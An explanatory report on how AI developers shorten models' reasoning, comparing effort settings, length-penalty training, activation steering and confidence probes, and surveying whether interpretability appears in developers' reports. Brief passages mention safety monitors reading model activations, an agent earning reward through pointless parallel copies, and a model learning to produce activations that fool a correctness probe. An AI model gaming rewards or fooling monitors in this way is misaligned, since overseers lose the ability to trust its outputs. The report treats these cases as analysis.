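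Developers can also limit Claude's token use directly. They can set a maximum output length, which cuts the response off even if it is unfinished, or a task budget, which Anthropic trained Claude to respect by wrapping up as it nears the limit. Qwen's thinking budget also imposes a cutoff, but only on the reasoning.

Anthropic recalibrated the effort levels for Sonnet 5.5, so a given level doesn't produce the same amount of thinking as it did on Sonnet 5. Comparisons of Claude models by effort level have to account for such changes. The default level also changed, from high on Opus 5 and earlier Opus models to medium on Opus 5.5. A company that upgraded from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without specifying a level might use fewer tokens just because its requests now run at a lower setting.

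Token use also depends on task difficulty. According to Hallie, a larger model tends to use more tokens than a smaller one on routine work because it adds unnecessary checks. On harder work, the smaller model uses tokens on failed attempts, while the larger one finishes in fewer steps. Opus 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4.5 on software repairs might therefore shrink or reverse on easy requests.

### Kaplan on algorithmic progress

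In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, addressed the causes of recent progress in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Kaplan was responding to Pachocki, who had published OpenAI's figures and proposed using them to set common limits on development.

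Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic still needs computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

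"Algorithmic progress" here covers anything that gets more capability from the same computation, which could include better data, a new architecture or a better way of rewarding the model. Neither 机器之心 nor Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan named a technique. The claim is about the cost of training, and a model that is cheap to train may still use many tokens in its answers.

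Some of the numbers do bear on token use indirectly. 机器之心 gives each model's loss alongside its score on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
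| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored about ten points higher, so the gain came from later training. OpenAI's o1 also had the same loss as GPT-4o, on OpenAI's own scale, and scored 15.5 points higher. Much of o1's advantage came from learning to write a long chain of thought, which uses more tokens.

Lower pretraining loss may reduce token use. Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. Anthropic's loss fell faster in 2026 than before, so its newer models may need to write out fewer steps, for the reason Pachocki gave for OpenAI's models. The table can't confirm this because AECI measures scores, not tokens. Anthropic also tested the Claude models in their best internal configuration, which may have used many tokens.

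### Google's thinking budgets and thinking levels

Google first let developers control thinking by setting a budget in tokens. In 2025, the thinking budget for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be set from 0, which turned thinking off, to 24,576. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 128 to 32,768, so its thinking couldn't be turned off. A response could run over or under the budget. Developers could also let the model decide how much to think.

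Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 shows scores on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond rising with the thinking budget. Google credits reinforcement learning with teaching the models to use extra computation before they answer. It also says that distillation from a larger model's token probabilities improved Flash and smaller models. To save storage, Google kept only an approximation of those probabilities, covering a limited number of tokens at each step. Google does not describe either method as a way to get the same answer from less reasoning.

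Google moved from token budgets to named thinking levels with Gemini 3 in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro launched with low and high, and Gemini 3 Flash added minimal and medium. Google describes the levels as relative allowances rather than guaranteed numbers of tokens, much as Anthropic describes effort. Developers lose some control over cost, but the model can adjust its thinking to the problem.

In September 2025, Google said updated previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens, respectively, than the previous versions. It attributed part of Flash-Lite's saving to more concise answers, so the 50% figure doesn't reflect shorter reasoning alone. In December, Google said Gemini 3 Flash used 30% fewer tokens on average than Gemini 2.5 Pro on typical traffic.

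Outsiders can't repeat a measurement made on Google's traffic, and an average over everyday requests may not hold for hard problems. Chen and colleagues' AIME example, in which Gemini 3 Flash used far more tokens than GPT-5.2, doesn't contradict Google's figure, because it covers one problem and uses a different baseline. Gemini 3 Pro appears to use fewer tokens in Moonshot's comparison with Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had no reason to flatter a competitor, so its comparison is better evidence of Gemini 3 Pro's brevity than a launch post would be, but it doesn't show how Google achieved it.

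Gemini 4 still has graded effort levels, but comparisons with it need care. Franzen reports that Anthropic's launch table lists FrontierCode scores of 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at xhigh effort and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Carbon may have used far fewer tokens to reach its lower score. When Franzen wrote on 9 November, Google had opened Carbon only to selected users, so most developers couldn't run it and count the tokens.

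### Meta's penalty on thinking time

Meta disclosed more, although its Muse Spark was also a closed model at launch. In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), published in April, Meta says that its reinforcement learning "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time". On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking longer. The penalty then made it compress its reasoning and solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, after which it lengthened its solutions again and scored higher still. The early growth fits DeepSeek's simplified model of effort, in which longer reasoning is worthwhile until the downside of another token outweighs its benefit. Meta doesn't give the formula, the size of the penalty or a comparison with a model trained without it, so nobody could reproduce the result from the post. But Meta does name the method and describe its effect during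 training, which shows that a company can disclose this much while keeping its model closed.

### Checking token counts and checking causes

Anyone with access to two models can compare how many output tokens they use on the same tasks, even if the provider hides the chain of thought, because the provider still bills for those tokens. A fair test needs several runs, because a model's token use varies a lot between attempts. It also needs several effort settings, so that the tester can compare the models at equal accuracy.

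Artificial Analysis publishes how many tokens each model uses to complete its Intelligence Index. The blog monkfrom.earth lists three of these totals from spring 2026: 58 million output tokens for Muse Spark, 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 scored 57 on the index, Opus 4.6 scored 53, and Muse Spark scored slightly lower than Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 therefore used 31% more tokens than GPT-5.4 and scored lower, even if it used fewer tokens than earlier Claude models.

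The same totals support Meta's claim that Muse Spark uses tokens efficiently, since it used 63% fewer than Opus 4.6 for a similar score. They don't show that the penalty on thinking time was responsible. Meta had also rebuilt its pretraining, and a better base model might have needed less reasoning even without the penalty. To separate the two effects, Meta would have to train the same base model with and without the penalty. Outsiders can't run this test because they don't have the base model or the training system.

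Even when a developer shows internal evidence to an outside evaluator, the causes may not become public either. METR, which evaluates AI systems, saw such evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The assessment wasn't about token use, but a training method that made reasoning much shorter would also be valuable to competitors.

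## Experiments that shorten reasoning with interpretability

Outsiders can test whether interpretability could have shortened the reasoning of OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, though they can't see how the companies did it. In 2025, several research groups used activations to cut the output of open-weight models by 11% to 71%, usually with little change in accuracy. Interpretability can therefore shorten reasoning, but it is harder to show that it does so better than black-box training. The studies rarely compare the two, and most of the models they used had learned their reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, which was trained without a reward for brevity.

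### How steering shortens a solution

After each layer of the network, a token's activations form a list of numbers, often several thousand long, which researchers treat as a vector. To make a steering vector for shorter reasoning, they:

1. collect long and short solutions to mathematics problems,
2. run them through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer,
3. average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other, and
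4. add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes a new solution.

In symbols:

v = mean(short) − mean(long)

new activation = old activation + γ × v

In an invented example, each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (3, 1) for short solutions and (1, 2) for long ones. Then v is (2, −1). With γ at 0.5, an activation of (1, 3) becomes (2, 2.5). The weights stay the same, but the later layers work from the altered numbers, which makes tokens typical of a short solution more likely.

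In *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) needed only 50 pairs of long and short solutions to build a steering vector. The model being steered wrote the long solutions, and GPT-4o wrote the short ones under instructions to use mathematics and very little English. They computed the vector from the activations at the last token of each solution, then added it at every token the model wrote.

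Steering has no effect if its strength γ is too low, and can make the output incoherent if γ is too high. Azizi and colleagues chose γ by limiting the change in the model's next-token probabilities to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001. For small pushes, the divergence is at most about ¼γ²a², where *a* measures how strongly the vector moves the model's output scores, so the limit is γ = 2√0.001 / a, or about 0.063 / a, before a correction for curvature. If *a* were 0.2, γ could be up to about 0.32. When they increased γ step by step on one model, accuracy started dropping when γ was close to the calculated limit.

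The method works only if long and short solutions differ in a consistent direction. To check this, Azizi and colleagues made one vector from MATH500 and another from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. On MATH500, the GSM8K vector cut solutions to 1,631 tokens, close to the 1,543 with the MATH500 vector.

In *SEAL*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) targeted re-checking more directly. They had each model solve 1,000 training problems, split the solutions at blank lines into "thoughts", and sorted the thoughts by keyword. Some keywords, for example "Alternatively", marked a transition to another approach, others marked reflection, in which the model checks its work, and all remaining thoughts counted as execution. The vector was the average activation for execution minus the average for the other two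 types. SEAL adds it only at blank lines, where the model is about to start a new thought.

With SEAL, DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model used 2,661 tokens on MATH500 instead of 3,389, and its accuracy rose from 85.8% to 89.4%. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 67.0% to 78.0%, but much of that gain probably reflects a low baseline. In the SEAL tests, Chen and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which can make a small model get stuck repeating itself. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek's recommended random sampling instead, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 76.4% without steering. SEAL added only 1.4 points in that rerun.

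Huang and colleagues also found that steering harder stopped helping. They removed part of each activation instead of adding a fixed vector:

new activation = old activation − α × (the part of it that lies along the overthinking direction)

As the steering strength α rose, token use on MATH500 first fell, then levelled off, and above 1.5 climbed almost to its starting level. At these higher values the model could break down, in one case answering a simple question with a 1 followed by a long string of zeros. The researchers attributed this to noise in the steering direction, which they had estimated from a few hundred examples in thousands of dimensions. They found that ten dimensions accounted for over 70% of the variation in the activations, so they kept only the part of the direction that lay within a similarly small set of dimensions. With this method, which they call manifold steering,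 token use kept falling as α rose.

On the distilled 7B model, manifold steering reduced token use by 62% on GSM8K, 41% on MATH500 and 22% on AIME 2024, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. A steering direction derived from mathematics also reduced token use by 12% to 27% on programming and graduate-level science questions. The AIME accuracies deserve less weight because the test has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. An 8B model's AIME score rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, but responses were limited to 16,384 tokens and the unsteered model averaged over 11,000, so some of the gain may have come from more attempts finishing within the limit.

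It is also unclear what the direction represents. For long solutions, Huang and colleagues recorded the activation at the word "wait", partway through the reasoning. For short ones, they recorded it at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference between the two averages, so it must partly reflect the word and its position. Steering along it shortens solutions, but that doesn't establish that it isolates overthinking.

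### Stopping when a probe is confident

Steering changes how a model writes, whereas software can use a probe to determine when to stop the model. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) noted that a long chain of thought usually reaches an answer several times before it ends. They split each chain wherever words such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new line of reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the answer from each piece and judged whether it was right. The researchers then trained a probe to predict that judgement from the last-layer activations at the end of each piece.

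The probes worked well on the kind of problem they were trained on. Given a right answer and a wrong one, every probe scored the right one higher more than 70% of the time, and the best did so more than 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were also mostly well calibrated, so answers scored at about 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. Many of the best probes were linear, which suggests that information about whether an answer is right is easy to read from the activations. That information was much weaker in a chat model without reasoning training.

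To save tokens, Zhang and colleagues cut off the reasoning at the first answer whose score passed a threshold. They tested this on a distilled 8B model and the MATH problems:

| Rule for stopping | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never stop early | 88.6% | – |
| Stop at a score of 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Stop at a score of 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe gave 87.4% accuracy, compared with about 82.5% for stopping after a fixed number of answers at similar token use.

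The researchers applied these rules to chains the model had already finished. In the experiment, Gemini identified the answers, but a live system would also have to recognise each one as it appeared. Probes also transferred poorly between subjects. One trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on logic puzzles, barely above guessing. Probes trained on easier mathematics were badly calibrated on AIME, where a fixed threshold could stop the model at a wrong answer.

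Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether they are right but do not fully use it. Related work suggests that activations also contain information about how long a model's reasoning will be. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) describes a linear probe that uses a model's activations on the input to predict how many reasoning tokens it will use, before it starts reasoning.

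### What activations add to simpler methods

Some of these experiments include a black-box method that also works while the model is running, which gives a fairer test of what interpretability contributes. Chen and colleagues compared SEAL with a penalty on words. The software lowers the score of tokens such as "wait" and "alternatively" each time the model chooses its next token, without reading any activations. The table compares the tokens saved by the word penalty and by SEAL, calculated from their results:

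| Model size | MATH500: penalty / SEAL | GSM8K: penalty / SEAL | LiveCodeBench: penalty / SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26% / 30% | 45% / 50% | 14% / 16% |
| 7 billion | 17% / 21% | 23% / 29% | 12% / 13% |
| 32 billion | 7% / 19% | 8% / 25% | 3% / 12% |

The word penalty achieved roughly 80% to 90% of SEAL's saving on the two smaller models, but only a quarter to just over a third on the 32B model. SEAL was also at least as accurate as the penalty in almost every case. Chen and colleagues report that when the penalty suppresses some words, the model uses other words for more of its re-checking and switching. A larger model may be better at substituting words, but the pattern is tentative because it rests on only one model of that size.

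Azizi and colleagues compared steering with a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step in drafts of at most five words. These are the average tokens, with accuracy in per cent in brackets:

| Model and test | Ordinary reasoning | Short-draft prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 3,984 (88.8) | 1,852 (88.2) | 1,543 (89.0) |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 1,080 (88.6) | 550 (87.9) | 536 (88.6) |
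| Distilled Llama 8B, MATH500 | 3,554 (89.2) | 3,028 (88.8) | 2,353 (89.2) |
| Distilled Llama 8B, GSM8K | 2,610 (89.1) | 914 (89.1) | 850 (89.3) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 4,508 (93.8) | 3,400 (93.8) | 2,222 (94.2) |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 1,530 (96.5) | 1,116 (96.2) | 830 (96.4) |

Steering saved more tokens than the prompt every time, but the prompt alone achieved 44% to 97% of steering's saving. On QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, the prompt achieved about half, so steering again had its clearest advantage on the largest model. Azizi and colleagues also report that steering made an 8B model 2.73 times as fast on MATH500. The table doesn't support that figure, since cutting the 8B model's tokens by a third would normally make it about 1.5 times as fast.

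Probing can be compared with software that uses the model's output to decide when to stop reasoning. Dynasor interrupts the model every 32 tokens, prompts it for its current answer, and stops once the model seems certain. DEER stops when the model's output probabilities show enough confidence. Huang and colleagues found that Dynasor saved 21% of tokens on MATH500 with the distilled 8B model, and in Azizi and colleagues' results DEER saved 20%. Neither method lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues' probe saved 19% with the same model and problem set at equal accuracy. The three experiments used different settings, but they give little reason to think that reading activations finds a better stopping point than monitoring the output. The probe has less overhead than Dynasor, which must generate extra text at every check.

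### Later work and larger models

Research in 2026 has concentrated on the risk of steering models too far towards brevity. Steering by a fixed amount affects every problem, including those that need more reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) argues that steering a model away from overthinking without defining a target can make it think too little. It reports that efficient reasoning steps cluster in one region of the activation space, which could serve as the target.

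ReBalance, the method in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, adjusts its steering as the model writes. It steers towards brevity when the model's confidence varies widely, which it treats as a sign of overthinking, and towards exploring alternatives when confidence stays high, which it treats as a sign of too little thinking. The researchers tested it on four models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *CATS*, by Zhang and Wang, separates redundancy that damages the answer, such as drifting logic, from harmless repetition, and steers at the level of single tokens. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models by editing explanations of their activations.

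The largest models steered in the experiments above have 32 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes also worked on a 70B model, but they tested early stopping only on an 8B one. Kimi K3, by comparison, uses 104 billion parameters for every token. It is unclear from these results whether the savings would persist at that scale. Manifold steering's saving on GSM8K fell from 71% on a 1.5B model to 41% on a 14B model, and Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models overthink less. On MATH500 and AIME, however, the saving was larger on the 14B model.

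Most of the steering and probing researchers named here work at universities, though one of SEAL's authors is at Intel. Staff at companies that train language models have instead published training methods, including NVIDIA's DLER and *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, which has authors at Tencent. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, trains a model in several stages to adapt the length of its reasoning.

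### What training achieves on similar models

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, used a length reward on the same distilled 7B model that the steering studies used. A wrong response earns 0, and a correct one earns:

reward = 1 − α × σ((length − mean) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation come from the correct responses to the same problem. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so for any α below 1 a correct response always scores higher than a wrong one. In the example used for Moonshot, the six correct responses had a mean length of about 7,830 tokens and a standard deviation of about 3,390. With α at 0.2, the 4,000-token response would score 0.95 and the 14,000-token response 0.83.

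After 100 training steps on 3,200 problems, the model used 16% fewer tokens on AIME 2024, 37% fewer on MATH500 and 65% fewer on GSM8K. Accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points respectively. Raising α saved more tokens but lowered accuracy further. At equal token use, this training gave higher accuracy than fine-tuning on the shortest correct responses or training on pairs of long and short ones.

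Some of that saving came from the training software rather than the length reward. The software divided each response's signal by its length, which favors short correct answers, so responses on MATH500 and AIME became shorter even with α at 0. When the researchers removed the division, training with α at 0 no longer changed response length.

They also found that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, can undo a developer's choice of α. Suppose every response to a problem is correct, with rewards spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. The mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12, so the advantage of the shortest response is:

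(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

Since α cancels out, even a tiny length penalty pushes hard towards brevity. In their test, responses shortened rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply.

Arora and Zanette say that their penalty generally lowers accuracy slightly. In DLER, Liu and colleagues attribute such losses to the training algorithm rather than the penalty. With the 7B model limited to 4,000 tokens, all 16 attempts early in training scored zero on nearly half of the problems, so the model learned nothing about how to solve them. They discarded these problems and those on which every attempt succeeded. They also scaled rewards across the whole batch instead of within each problem, which raised accuracy on AIME by about 3% for about the same number of tokens.

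Their other main change was to raise the upper limit on clipping, which stops training from changing a token's probability too much in one step. Clipping affected about 1% of tokens, but these included many instances of "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". The higher limit let the model keep learning when to use those words. SEAL's researchers had identified similar words as signs of wasted reasoning, so both groups were working on the same behaviour, SEAL's through activations and this one through training statistics.

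DLER needed these corrections to cut token use substantially without losing accuracy. A version that sets tighter limits on easier problems cut token use by a further 11% on the 7B model. With only a small training set, accuracy fell on some tasks. Selectively merging the trained weights with the original ones restored it while still cutting token use by 47%.

*The Art of Efficient Reasoning* extends the evidence to newer and larger models. Wu and colleagues trained seven Qwen3 models, using about 200,000 GPU-hours, mostly to find out which choices matter. On AIME 2025, the 30B reasoning version cut its token use from 17,300 to 14,800 while its average score rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. When a small model trained only on problems it usually failed, its reasoning collapsed because it rarely earned a reward for a correct answer and the length penalty dominated. Training on easier problems was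 stable, and the brevity learned on mathematics carried over to programming, much as steering vectors did.

They also tested a length reward like that of Kimi k1.5. It did best when the small model was limited to 2,000 tokens, but the model's reasoning deteriorated when the limit was 32,000. This resembles the length-overfitting that Moonshot described but did not measure.

### Why the figures don't give a ranking

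Several studies used DeepSeek's distilled 7B model and the same tests. The table lists the tokens each method saved and, in brackets, the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, original experiment | 21% (+3.6) | 29% (+0.4) | – |
| SEAL, rerun for the manifold study | 31% (−0.4) | 27% (+0.2) | 13% (−3.3) |
| Steering from 50 pairs | 61% (+0.2) | 50% (0.0) | – |
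| Manifold steering | 41% (+0.2) | 62% (+0.1) | 22% (+3.3) |
| Length reward, 100 training steps | 37% (−2.2) | 65% (−1.7) | 16% (−3.3) |

The two rows for SEAL come from the same method on the same model, but on MATH500 they differ by ten points in tokens saved and four in accuracy, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. The best steering results therefore may not be better than the length reward, even though they show similar or larger savings without losing accuracy.

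The test conditions explain some of this. Huang and colleagues stopped every response at about 16,000 tokens, while Arora and Zanette allowed 32,000. The unshortened model therefore averaged about 13,000 tokens on AIME in Arora and Zanette's study, compared with 10,784 in Huang's, which left more to cut. Arora and Zanette also averaged ten attempts at each AIME problem, whereas the AIME scores Huang and colleagues report all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30, which is consistent with a single attempt at each.

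Some choices in these experiments may also favor steering. Huang and colleagues selected the steering strength for this model on MATH500 and then reported results on the same test. Azizi and colleagues took their 50 pairs of solutions from the test sets, although the success of the GSM8K vector on MATH500 suggests that this made little difference. Their comparison with SEAL is less reliable. The token counts and accuracies they report for SEAL on the 7B model are identical to those that Chen and colleagues published, so they probably copied them. But their unsteered model used 3,984 tokens on MATH500, while Chen and colleagues' used 3,389. Measured against the larger number, SEAL appears to save 33% instead of 21%.

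The table also omits the strongest training result, DLER's average saving of over 70% across its own tests, which exceeds every MATH500 saving listed. One pair of numbers per method is not enough because the saving from either family varies with the strength applied. At a higher strength, for example, manifold steering saved 77% on MATH500 but lost accuracy. A fair comparison would plot accuracy against tokens for each method at several strengths, using the same model, limits and number of attempts.

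Huang and colleagues didn't compare manifold steering with training. They argue that no direct comparison is needed because training is expensive and steering is independent of it. Expense is a weak reason for a developer, which has to train its model anyway and may need only another hundred steps. If the two methods are independent, that is a reason to test them together.

### Changing the serving system or the weights

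A developer can quickly build a steering vector from 50 pairs of solutions and use it without retraining the model. Adding the vector takes almost no computation, and the developer can change its strength or switch it off for any request, much like an effort setting. Arora and Zanette's method requires training a separate model for each value of α. DeepSeek avoided this in V4.1-Flash by training one model to respond to a requested effort level, but that required a more elaborate training run.

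Steering makes the serving system more complicated. The software that runs the model has to intervene at the right layer and, in SEAL's case, at the right tokens, while handling many users' requests together. The developer also has to rebuild or at least re-test the steering vector whenever it updates the weights. With a probe, the developer has to run an extra classifier and needs labelled answers for each subject. However, after training with a length penalty, the developer runs the new weights exactly as it ran the old ones.

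A developer could also use steering without changing its serving software. Azizi and colleagues add the same vector at every token the model writes, so a developer could get nearly the same effect by adding a constant to one layer's weights, though the constant would also act on the user's prompt. Alternatively, the developer could use steering to generate short solutions and fine-tune the model on them.

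Only someone who holds a model's weights can use Azizi and colleagues' method, although they say it suits closed models as well as open ones. Someone who uses a model through a provider's interface can ask for shorter reasoning in the prompt or choose a lower effort setting, but can't read or change the model's activations.

### Testing the two together

None of the four steering and probing studies from 2025 tests its method on a model already trained to reason more briefly. Azizi and colleagues write that steering is compatible with other kinds of compression, but their experiments apply it alone. The distilled models learned from R1's long solutions, so the savings show how much interpretability can shorten reasoning in models that nobody had tried to make brief. Moonshot, DeepSeek and the other developers already train for brevity, so they would care about how many more tokens interpretability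 could save on top of that training.

In a hypothetical example, a model uses 4,000 tokens on a set of problems. Steering alone cuts this to 2,400, training with a length penalty alone cuts it to 1,600, and combining them cuts it to 1,500, all at equal accuracy. Steering then saves 1,600 tokens (40%) on the original model but only 100 (about 6%) on the trained one, so a developer already using the length penalty would gain only the smaller saving from interpretability.

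Training and interpretability methods may save many of the same tokens, because both reduce re-checking. Moonshot found that repeated verification became much rarer after training with Toggle, which leaves less for a steering vector to suppress. But training may also miss some waste, or shorten reasoning that a hard problem needs. Running Zhang and colleagues' probe on a model trained with DLER would help show how much the savings overlap. If the model still wrote many tokens after the probe gave high confidence that its answer was correct, interpretability could shorten its reasoning further.

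A developer could also use the probe during training by penalizing only the tokens that follow the first answer the probe rates as correct. The model could then reason for as long as a hard problem required, without a token budget for each problem. To measure what interpretability added, the developer would train a second copy with an ordinary length penalty and compare the two at equal accuracy. The developer would also have to check that the model hadn't learned to produce activations that made the probe rate wrong answers as correct.

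## Where interpretability appears in developers' documents

A developer that had used interpretability to shorten reasoning might mention a probe, a steering vector, or research on a circuit, which is a group of connected parts of a network that together perform some function. It might also mention a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features people can recognize. A search for these and related terms finds no use of interpretability in DeepSeek's report on V4. OpenAI's documents on Astra mention probes and activations, but for testing and monitoring the model. Anthropic went a little further and examined a model's activations while the model kept reconsidering an answer without making progress.

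### What the search terms find

Counting matches for interpretability terms would be misleading, because many of them also have ordinary engineering meanings. *DeepSeek-V4* uses several in passages that don't explain the model's behaviour. "Activation" appears in "activation function", a fixed formula inside the network, and in "activation checkpointing", which saves memory during training by recomputing some values as needed. "Attention head" appears in the description of the architecture, "sparse" describes a type of attention, and "probes" is a verb in a caption about a mathematics test.

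The table sorts the relevant passages by whether the developer used interpretability as the source of a method, to diagnose a problem during training, to explain a result afterwards, or for safety. A near case is one where the developer measured or controlled something inside the network without asking what it represented. The table covers all of V4's report and Pachocki's essay, but Astra's system card only as far as the first biology tests and K2.5's report only as far as its architecture.

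| Document | What appears | Class | Did it affect the model's training? | Does it concern length, repetition or overthinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Attention sinks, cited for a change to attention | Near case: source of a method | Yes, through the architecture | No |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Extreme values behind failures in training | Near case: diagnosis during training | Yes | No |
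| *DeepSeek-V4* | Teachers' last-layer activations, stored for distillation | None: a way to save space | Yes | No |
| *Kimi K2.5* | A limit on attention scores | Near case: control during training | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, system card | Probes that identify refusals | Safety | Not as described | No |
| OpenAI, system card | Activation monitoring, under investigation | Safety | Not as described | Indirectly: short reasoning is one motive |
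| Pachocki | Monitors with access to the network's internals | Safety | Only the monitor's training | No |

The evidence that developers don't credit interpretability is strongest for V4. DeepSeek doesn't attribute the different lengths of V4's reasoning modes to any study of the model's internals. The same can't be assumed of the reports on Kimi k1.5, DeepSeek-R1, V3.2, Qwen3 and Gemini, or of Anthropic's system cards, without searching each one.

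### What DeepSeek measured inside V4

DeepSeek did look inside V4 when training went wrong. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of several hundred small networks, called experts. During training, the loss sometimes jumped suddenly, and going back to an earlier copy of the model helped only temporarily. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the jumps consistently coincided with extreme values in the expert layers, and that the router seemed to make these values worse. DeepSeek had also made its training software exactly repeatable, which makes such failures easier to trace to a particular calculation.

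DeepSeek adopted two fixes. In the first, called anticipatory routing, the router chooses experts using an older copy of the weights, while the rest of the network uses the current copy. This breaks a cycle in which routing and outliers made each other worse. It adds about 20% to training time while it is on, so the system uses it only for a period after a jump. The second fix limits the values directly. Each expert multiplies pairs of numbers, one of which gates the other. DeepSeek keeps the gated number between −10 and 10 and the gate at or below 10, so a value of 250 would become 10.

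Under a broad definition, this work is interpretability, because DeepSeek traced a problem to particular activations and changed them. But it didn't ask what the outliers represented, and it says it doesn't yet understand why either fix works. The fixes were meant to stabilize training, and DeepSeek reports no effect on how V4 reasons. For future models, it plans to monitor more internal measurements to predict such failures.

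V4's attention sinks are closer to a borrowed finding. An attention head divides its attention among earlier tokens, and the shares normally have to add up to 1. Xiao and colleagues had found that trained models put a surprising amount of attention on the first few tokens, even when those tokens meant little, apparently because the attention had to go somewhere. V4 gives each head a learned number, z′, that can absorb the surplus:

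share of token j = exp(z_j) / (Σₖ exp(z_k) + exp(z′))

Here z_j is the head's score for token j. Suppose two earlier tokens both have a score of 0. Without z′, each gets half of the attention. If z′ is 2, the denominator is 1 + 1 + 7.39 = 9.39, so each token gets about 11% and most of the attention goes to neither.

DeepSeek cites Xiao and colleagues for this, so a study of patterns inside trained models influenced V4's design. But it is a weak example of spillover from safety research, because Xiao and colleagues were trying to make models handle long texts efficiently. The change also affects how V4 processes earlier text, and DeepSeek doesn't connect it with how much text V4 generates.

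DeepSeek's distillation system also handles activations, but it does so to save storage space. Every teacher's probabilities for a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens would be too large to store, so the system stores the activations from each teacher's last layer instead. During training, it passes them through the teacher's prediction head, which converts activations into a score for every possible next token.

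The logit lens, an interpretability method, applies the same operation to earlier layers to show what a model would predict if it stopped partway through the network. DeepSeek applies it only to the last layer, which recovers the teacher's ordinary output and shows nothing about the steps that led to it. A report can therefore describe in detail how activations are stored and reused without describing any interpretability work.

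DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its own developers and researchers who used V4-Pro for programming, and their complaints included occasional overthinking. DeepSeek could have used a probe like the one Zhang and colleagues built to check whether V4 had already reached the right answer in those cases, but it doesn't report doing so.

### How Moonshot corrected K2.5's habits

Moonshot also controls some values inside its models. *Kimi K2.5* says that Moonshot trained K2, the base for K2.5, with QK-Clip to keep training stable. When an attention head's largest score passes a limit, QK-Clip scales down the weights that produce the head's scores. DeepSeek found QK-Clip unnecessary for V4 because V4's architecture already normalizes the quantities used to calculate the scores. Like DeepSeek's limit on expert values, QK-Clip prevents a numerical failure and doesn't target a way of reasoning.

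When Moonshot did want to change how K2.5 approached a task, it relied on behaviour that it could count. For Agent Swarm, its system of parallel copies, Moonshot identified two bad habits that training could produce. In "serial collapse", the main agent does everything itself. In "spurious parallelism", it launches many copies without dividing the work sensibly, because it earns a reward for launching them. The reward has a term to counter each habit:

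reward = λ₁ × (reward for launching copies) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (reward for the result)

The first term discourages the main agent from working alone, and the second makes pointless copies less rewarding. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end the reward depended only on the result. Calculating the two terms requires data on how many copies the agent launched and whether they finished, but not on its activations. Toggle doesn't require data on activations either.

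K2.5's report also contains an explanation that interpretability could have tested. Reinforcement learning on images improved K2.5's scores on three tests that contain only text:

| Test | Before training on images | After |
|---|---|---|
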